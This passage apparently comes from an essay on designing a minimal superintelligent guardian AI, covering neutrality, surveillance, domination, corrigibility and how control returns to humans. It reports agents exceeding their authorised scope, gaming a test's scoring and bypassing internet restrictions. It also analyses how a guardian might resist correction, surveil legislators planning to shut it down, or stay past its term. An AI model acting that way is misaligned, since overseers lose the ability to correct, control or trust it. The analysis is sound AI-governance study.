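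Sunstein's criticism shows that an arrangement's existence is not a sufficient reason to protect it, though it does not show that every status quo is unjust. The criticism applies especially to the switch-on baseline, which depends on an arbitrary date. If someone had switched on such a guardian in the United States in 1850, it would have treated slavery as normal and abolition as a disturbance.

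The never-acted baseline is better in this respect, because it lets people abolish slavery themselves. But the guardian's protective duties might still interfere with abolition. The American Civil War killed more than 600,000 people, so a death-toll clause with a limit of 500,000 would have required the guardian to stop it. The guardian could have done so by making the North accept secession or by making the South give up slavery, and the clause gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

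### Nozick's reply

Nozick argued that a rule can affect people unequally and still be neutral if there is an independent reason for it. He was answering people who call a minimal state biased because its rules help some more than others. He imagined a society in which some men are potential rapists and no women are. A law against rape would benefit women more than men, but it would be absurd for the potential rapists to complain that the law is not neutral between the sexes, because there is a good reason to forbid rape that has nothing to do with favouring women.

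This is neutrality of justification, which unequal effects alone do not refute. Critics of a minimal mandate therefore have to do more than show that it leaves some people worse off.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of leaving present holdings alone, because the independent reason has to support the particular rule. Unlike the reason to forbid rape, the reason to protect a landowner's title depends on who held what in the past, at least on Nozick's theory. He thought people are entitled to what they hold only if they or earlier owners justly acquired it and passed it on, and he included a principle of rectification for cases where they did not. Many of the world's land titles go back to conquest, so a guardian that protected them all as they stood would be ignoring the theory that was supposed to make its protection neutral.

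The superintelligence could instead investigate the history of every property title and return what earlier generations stole. That would be one of the largest redistributions ever attempted, and people who reject Nozick's theory of property would have no reason to accept the results.

### What happens if the guardian only watches

Even if everyone accepted the starting distribution, it would not stay the same. Suppose a group of families holds 1% of the world's resources, and its holdings grow 2% a year faster than everyone else's. After 200 years, the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's has grown by a factor of 1.02^200, or about 52.5, from 1:99 to 52.5:99. The group now holds about 35% of the total.

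| Years of watching | Share if the group grows 1% a year faster | Share if it grows 2% a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| 200 | 6.9% | 35% |
| 300 | 17% | 79% |

Nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract, and no catastrophe has occurred, so the guardian has had no reason to act. But when people choose humanity's future after 200 years, one group will own more than a third of everything. Unless the rule for making that choice shuts out the influence of wealth, that group will have far more say than it had at the start.

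A defender of the mandate could answer that humans produced this result and their governments could have prevented it with taxes. Few fortunes keep such a lead for two centuries, because heirs divide them, spend them and make bad investments. The result also depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the table, a lead of 1% a year leaves the group with only 7%.

But by preventing the worst wars and revolutions, which have destroyed many great fortunes in the past, the guardian gives this fortune more time to grow. Its designers also chose how long it would stay, and any length of time would have affected who was powerful at the end. If they had chosen 100 years instead of 200, the group would have had about 7% when the guardian left.

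Telling the guardian to hold every group's share constant would not be neutral either. The same arithmetic applies to a religion whose membership grows 2% a year faster than the rest of the population because its members have more children. To keep the religion's share at 1%, the guardian would have to limit how many children members have or stop people from converting to it. Many people who would cap the fortune would be horrified by this, so they would need to explain why the guardian should limit growth in wealth but not growth in membership.

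### Harm that breaks no rule

Giving each person a world of their own would make people less dependent on who owns what. ELYSIUM, an online proposal, takes Nozick's framework about as far in this direction as it can go. A powerful AI called an Advocate builds each person a separate utopia suited to them. A few rules apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one's utopia as a weapon against others.

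A critic of the proposal tried to show that its rules could fail even if they were perfectly enforced. In his example, Bob wishes nobody harm, but he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and he believes that such an AI must punish heretics like Steve. Bob's Advocate may create new minds only if they would enthusiastically consent to existing, and it may not torture them. So it designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become under certain circumstances. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a duty to exist. He suffers terribly, but purely because of how his mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve would see OldSteve as a version of himself and be horrified, but he never finds out.

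The author suggested several repairs. One was to keep advocates from knowing that particular outsiders exist, so that Bob's advocate would never have heard of Steve. The author conceded that the advocate might still create someone similar to Steve. Another was to let anyone stop a computation in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as it used. The critic replied that ten people with modest needs could then destroy nine people they disliked. If everyone starts with one unit of resources, the ten could give up nine of their ten units and live on the one left.

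Another commenter thought the danger depended on the Advocates being much cleverer than the AIs that check for aggression. But the Advocate in the example obeys every rule those AIs enforce, so it doesn't need to be clever enough to deceive them. The example is weaker as evidence that no list of rules could work, since someone can add a rule against creating minds like OldSteve. The critic answered that people can close only the loopholes they can think of, while a cleverer AI can look for others. He thought it would be safer to give Steve some influence over which attitudes toward him an AI may adopt.

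The problem is less severe under the Gatekeeper, which does not aim to punish anybody. But it arises whenever a guardian lets other people own powerful AIs and protects everyone else with a fixed list of prohibitions. The owner of such an AI could bankrupt a rival, turn his children against him or talk him into signing away his rights, all without force or fraud. To prevent this, the designers could replace the list with a general duty to protect people from harm. The guardian would then have to decide, for example, whether a daughter who leaves her father's church after long conversations with a neighbour's AI has been harmed or has changed her mind.

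## The powers a small mandate needs

A mandate's scope is the list of things a guardian has to do, and its power is whatever the guardian must be able to do to carry them out. If a government asks a machine to run its dams, negotiate its trade treaties and set its interest rates, the scope is wide, but the machine never has to enter anyone's house. If the government asks it only to stop people from boiling water, the scope is tiny, but the machine has to watch every kitchen in the country.

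The power needed to prevent a rival superintelligence depends on how many places a rival could come from and how early the guardian has to catch it. Removing other duties from the mandate doesn't reduce that power, because it changes neither factor.

### What it takes to stop one engineer

Tegmark's Gatekeeper only has to prevent another superintelligence. If an engineer rents a warehouse, fills it with second-hand chips and starts training an AI that she says will design antibiotics, the Gatekeeper must first find out that the warehouse exists.

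To stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, the guardian has to watch every place where one could be built. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report that several writers think AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. They add that cutting-edge research usually takes major investment, which fairly modest surveillance might detect. If a superintelligence takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, the guardian can watch a few hundred buildings and the factories that make the chips. If someone finds a method that works on a warehouse of old chips, it has to watch warehouses too, and further improvements might require it to watch people's homes. The same mandate therefore leaves people with less privacy as the methods improve.

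How bad this is depends partly on who sees the information. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think that ordinary top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse, and that letting citizens watch the authorities in return would check the abuse but destroy privacy. They favour automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless criteria agreed in advance are met. Thinthread, an early experiment of this kind at the US National Security Agency, kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to serious crime. It ended just before the attacks of September 2001, and a similar system without the protections eventually replaced it.

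A guardian could keep data secret better than any agency, because no official would need to see it. That would protect the engineer from nosy neighbours and corrupt policemen, but not from the guardian itself, which would still have access to the data.

Once it has found the warehouse, the guardian has to work out what she is doing. Training an AI to design antibiotics may look much like training one to design better AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Goertzel and Pitt's observation that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI, and that attempts to draw one have failed. The guardian may therefore need to read her notes and listen to her conversations, which would take away her freedom to explore an idea before she knows where it leads.

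If the guardian decides that a researcher is dangerous, it has to stop her before she has harmed anyone, by cutting the power, wrecking the chips or locking her up. Courts normally let accused people hear the evidence and answer it. In her case, explaining which of her ideas was dangerous could tell everyone else how to build a superintelligence, so the evidence would have to stay secret. She would lose the right to a public hearing, and the public would have one less way of checking whether the guardian was right.

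The guardian also has to defend itself, because anybody who wants to build a rival has a reason to disable the guardian first. It needs to protect its computers and power supply, and perhaps keep spare copies of itself. If "rival" covers anything that could stop it, the guardian also has a reason to watch journalists who investigate its weaknesses and legislators who plan to switch it off. This power may harm people the most, because it leaves them no remedy if the guardian misuses its other powers.

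Designers can avoid some of this with a cruder rule. If the guardian bans every computation above a fixed size, it doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions, and the engineer knows in advance what she may do. But the rule stops her even if she was telling the truth about the antibiotics.

### When almost anyone could be dangerous

Some technologies might require far more surveillance than this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

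Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained scattered across the landscape. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, people flee the cities, give up electricity, and live under constant surveillance with harsh punishments for owning the forbidden materials.

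His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
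- People's motives vary so much that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

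Threats of punishment do not deter the apocalyptic residual, and restricting materials does not help if they are already everywhere. Bostrom therefore thinks that states facing such a technology would have to intercept people as soon as they began to prepare an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost less than 1% of world output at $140 per person per year, a figure he uses as an example.

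The system would also accuse many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose the system detects 99% of them and wrongly accuses one in 1,000 other people. It would catch 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse only about one person in 10,000, and it would still miss 80 plotters who could each destroy a city.

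A superintelligence would probably make fewer mistakes, but it might need to know much more about everybody. A narrower mandate would not help much either. If one person could kill everyone on Earth, a guardian that only had to prevent extinction would still have to search the whole population for the same few people.

Bostrom adds that a single country could undo the protection. He thinks a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution guaranteed their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, however well it governed in other ways. People would lose the right to decide through their own government how much risk to accept.

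The economist Robin Hanson makes the most direct criticism in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or several other dangers. He also worries that extreme cases make a bad basis for policy, as lawyers say they do for law. The lack of a demonstrated trend is a serious problem for Goertzel's argument, which assumes that destructive power is increasing. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's, because a discovery like the glass-and-battery bomb could arrive without a prior trend.

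*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that few people want to cause global catastrophes. But if one person could cause a catastrophe alone, 8,000 people who wanted to would be more than enough. The objection is stronger if an attack takes a team of twenty experts, because they would have to find one another without alerting others. The post also questions whether continued technological development is inevitable. But if people decided to stop it, they would still need a way to catch anyone who carried on.

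Bostrom does not claim that the arguments for surveillance outweigh those against it, and he acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. Another forum post, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, described his plan as a supposed "one-size-fits-all antidote", but its author conceded to a commenter that this description was sloppy, because Bostrom offers only one consideration among others.

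He says the strength of the reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Suppose that probability is 10% and surveillance would prevent the devastation in four cases out of five. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny by more than 8 points, it would make the world more dangerous, even without counting the lost privacy.

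### Power that nobody uses

The drawbacks described so far arise when a guardian watches people or stops them. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that people can lose their freedom even if the guardian does neither. Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily. Someone with such power dominates her even if he never uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave still acts by permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

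Interference also need not involve domination. A government that collects taxes interferes with people, but in Pettit's view it does not dominate them if they control it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) quotes his condition that citizens must have "equally shared control" over those in power. By this standard, a guardian that leaves a village alone for 200 years may still dominate it if the villagers do not control the guardian.

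A defender of the guardian could answer that it cannot interfere at will, because its designers have fixed its goals. The kind master might change his mind, but a machine that could not change its goals would be more like a dam above the village, which could drown everyone but cannot choose to. This is a good answer for a guardian with a perfectly precise rule that everyone can verify, such as a device that can do nothing except melt any chip above a certain size.

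This argument is much less convincing for a guardian that has to use judgement. If the mandate forbids "dangerous" research, the guardian decides what is dangerous, and the engineer in the warehouse cannot overrule it. Binding the guardian may also only transfer the domination to its designers. If twenty people write permanent rules for 8 billion others and all their descendants, those others still live under rules they cannot control.

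Pettit allows some binding in advance. In one of his examples, a man who worries about his drinking gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man pleads for the key that evening and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with him but does not dominate him, because the man set the terms and can end the arrangement the next day.

Humanity could try something similar by voting to install a guardian that it could dismiss at five years' notice. The delay would stop people from switching it off in a panic. Those who voted against it, and those born later, would need regular chances to vote again. Dismissal would also have to work against a machine stronger than all of humanity. If it works only because the guardian chooses to obey, people depend on the guardian's goodwill, as a slave depends on his master's. If it works because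 someone holds a device that can defeat the guardian, that person has a great deal of power over everyone else. Dividing control of the device among many parliaments would reduce that danger but also make a justified dismissal harder.

Critics of Pettit object that his standard condemns too much, since almost any large enough group could overpower its neighbours if its members agreed to. A guardian might reduce domination by preventing companies, armies and warlords from acquiring superintelligences. But people can often use one of those powers to check another, and they would have no way to check the guardian. The guardian's restraint would make its rule more pleasant without giving people any control over it.

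### Authority over people who cannot check it

Rost examines a guardian with much better safeguards than most of the earlier proposals. He calls it bounded superintelligent authority and defines it by five conditions:

1. The AI is substantially more capable than any person or human institution across a broad range of matters that concern government.
2. A constitution limits it to a stated domain, such as monitoring existential risks.
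3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve its role.
5. They must also reauthorise it periodically.

He assumes that the AI at least tries to follow its mandate, so any problems he finds would remain even if its builders had made it reasonably well-behaved. He applies six criteria from political theory and AI safety research, and treats a proposal as inadequate if it fails any of them.

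| Criterion | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to rule, such as reasons that citizens can assess | Fails, and a solution needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, an obligation to justify decisions, and sanctions | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the AI or shut it down | Fails for now, with disputed prospects |
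| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the AI does | Fails, and a solution needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Society keeps working if the AI fails | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost traces many of these failures to an assumption he calls cognitive comparability. Theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled think in roughly the same way and at roughly the same level. A central bank knows more about money than a parliament, but legislators with a few economists on their staff can still see whether inflation is on target and question the bank's governor. If the bank explains itself badly, they can replace the governor. Rost argues that under a superintelligence, openness, questioning and sanctions would all weaken together,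 because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge how well the superintelligence performs.

He distinguishes reasoning that people haven't been able to inspect from reasoning they could never follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have solved that problem, but publishing a superintelligence's reasoning might not help if people can't follow it.

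Rost's historical example, the Roman dictatorship, also bears on binding a guardian in advance. The Romans could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost says these limits worked partly because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, who could punish him if he stayed on. A superintelligence might have little reason to fear punishment.

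People could perhaps judge a guardian by its results without understanding its reasons, as a patient might trust a surgeon with a good record. Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimacy, and suggests limiting the AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. But preventing rare catastrophes is one of the hardest areas to assess. Suppose a guardian closes 1,000 laboratories, each of which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that year. There is about a 90% chance that none would have caused one. If another guardian closes 1,000 harmless laboratories, people also see a year without a catastrophe. It could take many decades to tell the two guardians apart from their records.

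A minimal mandate might also grow. Rost expects legislatures to give a successful AI more tasks, one at a time and democratically. In a crisis, the AI might act outside its mandate and receive approval afterward because the action worked. The boundaries of its domain are vague too, so an AI that watches for engineered plagues might reasonably ask for control of hospitals, and then of farms.

Rost considers the objection that his result is circular. His criteria come from democratic theories that require citizens to understand and contest their rulers, so a ruler they cannot understand was bound to fail. He replies that the same criteria give varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not do. This reply is weak because those institutions consist of humans or use simple programs, so the variation does not show that a superintelligence could ever pass. He also argues,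 more convincingly, that it is better to state the criteria openly and ask, for each failure, whether the AI or the theory is at fault. But someone who thinks only good results matter can accept his analysis and still want the guardian.

### How hard a safe guardian would be to build

Rost assumes that the AI will behave well, but someone would have to make it do so. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI. If they are right, the Nanny loses much of its purpose, since Goertzel proposed it as a way to gain time to solve those problems.

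Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this claim in 2011, from an unnamed critic who thought a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a Friendly AI that improves itself. He called this "wholly implausible". He argued that a self-improving AI has to keep its goals while it rewrites its own mind, which raises philosophical problems nobody knows how to solve, and that creating anything massively more intelligent than oneself is hugely uncertain. The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman and would not rewrite itself quickly, so he considered it "merely" an enormous project in science and engineering.

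The two positions are compatible. Suppose a Friendly AI requires solutions to ten problems and a Nanny requires solutions to eight of them. Muehlhauser and Salamon would then be right that the Nanny needs most of the solutions. If the other two problems are by far the hardest, Goertzel would also be right that the Nanny is much easier to build.

Serious problems remain. The designers have to give the Nanny the goals they intended, and it has to apply words like "threat" and "death" sensibly in situations they never imagined. It must not exceed its instructions, even when doing so would help it achieve its goals. It also has to accept correction from people it could defeat. Rost sees three obvious ways to get it to accept correction. The AI might value correction, but that restates the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make resistance impossible, which nobody has demonstrated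 at this level of capability. Or it might be too weak to resist, in which case it is not the superintelligence he set out to examine. He also mentions that it might conclude that accepting correction helps it govern well, though that may be a version of the first answer.

Goertzel conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny could be much harder with some designs than with others. He had in mind systems whose programmers write down explicit goals, and he thought the task might be harder for an AI that closely copied the brain and that its designers barely understood. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, which do not closely copy the brain. But their developers do not write explicit goals into them either, so his optimism does not easily apply to them.

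Tests in 2026 gave some evidence that such systems do not reliably keep to their authorised scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a July test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety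 tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Tests of these systems give a reason to doubt that a capable system will stay within its assignment just because the assignment is written narrowly. However, the systems are not guardians, and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because people could still test it and refuse to release it. Once a guardian controlled the world's laboratories and power supplies, people might no longer have that option.

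### Doing without a single guardian

Peterson and her colleagues want to reduce the risks without putting any one machine in charge. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, since it combines human and machine intelligence and can do far more than any individual. It has no single goal, but when people deal with one another voluntarily, it tends toward changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and her colleagues would strengthen this tendency, because they doubt that any goals a designer wrote down would clearly serve people better.

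Peterson and her colleagues think secure computers are essential, because an AGI could find weaknesses in ordinary software and use them to escape the rules others tried to enforce. Engineers have known most of the techniques for building much more secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones until the new systems can replace them, much as cities make buildings safer against earthquakes whenever owners renovate.

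Against attacks with advanced nanotechnology, they favour an "active shield", a network of automatic defences that watch for attacks and watch one another. They expect defending against such an attack to be much more feasible than stopping anyone from attempting one. Everyone could inspect the design, and many countries would switch the network on at the same moment.

Such a network could be much harder to corrupt than one guardian. Suppose nine independent watchers decide by majority, and each has a 5% chance of going wrong. The chance that at least five go wrong is about 1 in 30,000. But if all nine share a flaw in their operating system, that chance could be as high as 5%, which is why Peterson and her colleagues strongly emphasize computer security.

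The shield would still be very powerful. Peterson and her colleagues say it would hold an effective monopoly of force, enforce "rules of voluntarism" and act physically against watchers that malfunctioned. People who wanted different rules could not resist it. Voluntarism is also a contested value, since Hale would have called many ordinary wage bargains coerced. Peterson and her colleagues recognise part of this problem, and suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space if human labour loses its value.

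People could also gain time by slowing AI development themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. This would require much less surveillance than a Panopticon, at least while the most advanced systems need huge data centres that only a few companies can afford. The evaluators would also be people, whom others could question and replace.

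As of early October 2026, the plan depends almost entirely on voluntary commitments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Six technology companies signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The agreement is voluntary, and Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'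 dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

Companies can also pause on their own. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). But a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is the coordination problem that made a guardian attractive. A binding treaty could help if inspectors could verify compliance. That would be fairly easy while building a dangerous AI takes a data centre the size of a town, but not if the engineer in the warehouse can build such an AI.

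## Handing the choice back to humans

People may accept a guardian more readily if they know it will leave. A handover clause has to specify when the guardian leaves, who takes over, and how those people make choices that affect everyone. Most of the proposed guardians have no such clause, and Goertzel's gives control to a more intelligent AI. A drafter who wants humans to end up in charge has to write most of the clause from scratch.

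### When the guardian leaves

The simplest rule is to set a date for the handover. Goertzel gave his Nanny 200 years. A date is easy to check and hard for the guardian to dispute, but it stays the same whatever people learn in the meantime.

Suppose that in year 20, researchers work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Goertzel would instruct the Nanny to hand over control within 200 years, which seems to let it leave early. Yet when he considers this case, he accepts that people would have to wait another 180 years and recommends patience. This may be because, as he says in reply to a different objection, the Nanny's goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the whole 200 years, so leaving early would go against them.

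The date can also come too soon. If nobody knows how to build a safe successor by year 200, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. He doesn't say who would decide this. If each 200-year term had a 30% chance of solving the problem (an invented figure), there would still be a 17% chance of having no solution after 1,000 years. Goertzel replied "Oops" to the case where someone finds a fatal flaw in year 1, and a fixed date doesn't help in that case either.

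A condition for handing the choice back can respond to what people learn. One candidate is Ord's existential security, which *What is existential security?* quotes him describing as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low because even a small yearly risk adds up. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 5,000 years is more than 99%.

The guardian would find this condition hard to judge. The risk may be low only because the guardian is there, so the guardian has to estimate how dangerous the world would be without it. It could withdraw from one area at a time, for example by leaving virus laboratories to human inspectors for ten years, but a decade without a rare disaster is weak evidence of safety. It also has a reason to set the standard too high. If it leaves too early, it may fail at its main task, but staying a century too long would not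 set back any of its goals.

Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to stop guessing if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. It would leave the problem unresolved and either call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. A handover clause could likewise require the guardian to ask people whenever it is unsure whether the condition holds, but this would not help if the guardian were confident but wrong.

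A human vote could correct these mistakes if the guardian obeyed the result. Voters could dismiss it in year 1 because of the flaw, or in year 20 because they no longer needed it. But they could also dismiss it in year 5 because of a false rumour. They would also depend on the guardian for much of what they knew about the danger, since it might have to keep its evidence secret.

| Situation | Fixed date | Condition judged by the AI | Human vote |
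|---|---|---|---|
| People solve the problem in year 20 | They wait 180 more years | It leaves if it agrees that they have solved it | It leaves if enough voters agree |
| The problem is unsolved in year 200 | It leaves anyway, unless someone relaunches it | It stays | Voters choose |
| Someone finds a fatal flaw in year 1 | The flaw lasts 200 years | It may stay, especially if the flaw affects its judgement | Voters can dismiss it |

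Drafters can combine these methods. The guardian could publish an assessment every ten years, voters could dismiss it after reading the assessment, and its term could end on a fixed date if they never did. The drafters would still have to choose a threshold for the dismissal vote. If dismissal takes 60% of the vote and only 55% want it, the guardian stays against the wishes of most voters. A lower threshold makes it easier for voters to dismiss the guardian in a panic.

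### What a long wait costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 11 billion over the 180 years in Goertzel's example, more than the number of people now alive. The total assumes that deaths continue at the present rate, and better human medicine would prevent some of them. But if a superintelligence could have cured ageing in year 20, the delay would still cause billions of deaths.

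Bostrom's simplest model asks how much risk people should accept if they want to live as long as possible. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

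(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

Few people would take a gamble that bad, and Bostrom goes on to more realistic models. In some, people care less about the distant future, or value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries. They can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is under ten years, and may be zero. The longest waits make sense when progress on safety is fairly slow but still worth having, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless.

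A wait of 180 years is far outside that range, unless the guardian also keeps people alive. The table below applies Bostrom's two death rates to a person who wants to live as long as possible and does not discount the future. It assumes, generously, that waiting makes superintelligence completely safe. The last column shows how dangerous an immediate launch would have to be before that person should prefer to wait.

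| Length of wait | Chance of living through it with a health clause | Chance without one | Launch risk that justifies waiting without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 99.6% | 88% | Above 11% |
| 20 years | 98.6% | 61% | Above 38% |
| 180 years | 88% | 1% | Above 96% |

Without a health clause, this person should prefer launching now, even with a 95% chance of human extinction, to a perfectly safe launch in 180 years. With a health clause that works as well as superintelligent medicine, any risk justifies waiting, because people would already live as long as superintelligence could make them live. Bostrom similarly thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. The extra risk of death would then be lower than the risk of waiting ten years at present.

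A drafter can't easily combine a minimal mandate with a long wait. A guardian that only prevents extinction and the rise of rivals has few duties, but it blocks technology that might have saved billions of people and does nothing to save them itself. If the drafter adds a duty to cure disease and ageing, a long wait becomes acceptable, but the mandate is no longer minimal.

As a compromise, the guardian could publish cures and let people decide whether to use them. This would be much less intrusive than a duty to abolish involuntary death, though it would still transform every society that accepted the cures. Human doctors might also slow ageing with narrow AI tools, if the guardian permitted them. The conflict hardly exists for someone who sees death at ninety as part of a good life.

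Even people who want to live longer can disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have less time to wait, and that the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. A healthy, prosperous 25-year-old could reasonably prefer a later, safer launch.

Bostrom's models also count only people who are alive now. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could in theory be best if all possible future people count and the delay lowers existential risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to cite the paper as vague support for acceleration, even though, in the critic's view, its calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but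 that it could be one part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In many of its scenarios, Bostrom's paper does favour moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing briefly before releasing it, but Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

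He models a series of safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three tests in a row, so the tests are good at catching very dangerous systems. They are poor at telling lower risks apart, since a system with a 10% risk passes all three 73% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 51% of the time. Even with such crude tests, a policy that responds to the results does better than a delay fixed in advance, which is a reason to bind the guardian to a condition rather than a date.

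### Who receives control

States are the obvious bodies to hand the choice to, because they already have parliaments, courts and treaties. But if each state had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as much say as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes depended on population, a dictator could cast hundreds of millions of them for people he had never consulted. A mandate that named particular states might also be useless after 200 years, since many would have merged, split or collapsed.

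A vote of all living adults would avoid these problems, but it would leave out children, who will live with the result the longest. The date of the vote would also affect the outcome, since a group whose members had large families would cast a bigger share of the vote after 200 years than after 20.

Future people may have the most at stake, but they can't vote. Trustees could vote for them, but the decision will help determine who those people are and what they want. If humanity settles the galaxy, trillions of people may be glad that it did, but none of them will exist to object if it stays on Earth. It is also unclear how many votes the trustees should have. If they had one for each person who might one day live, they would outvote everyone alive.

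If digital minds could vote, their owners could gain votes by making more of them. In a world with 8 billion human voters, a company that ran 9 billion copies of one loyal employee could win any election. The drafters could give each original person one vote to share among all their copies, but then a mind that had never been human would have no vote. If Goertzel copied himself and merged with other minds, as he hopes to, he might have one vote, several, or a share of someone else's.

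The guardian could avoid this by banning new digital minds until after the vote. But during the wait, it would be imposing one possible answer to a question the voters were supposed to decide.

### How the recipients choose

The decision rule can matter as much as the voters' opinions. In this invented example, 100 voters choose what to do with the galaxy:

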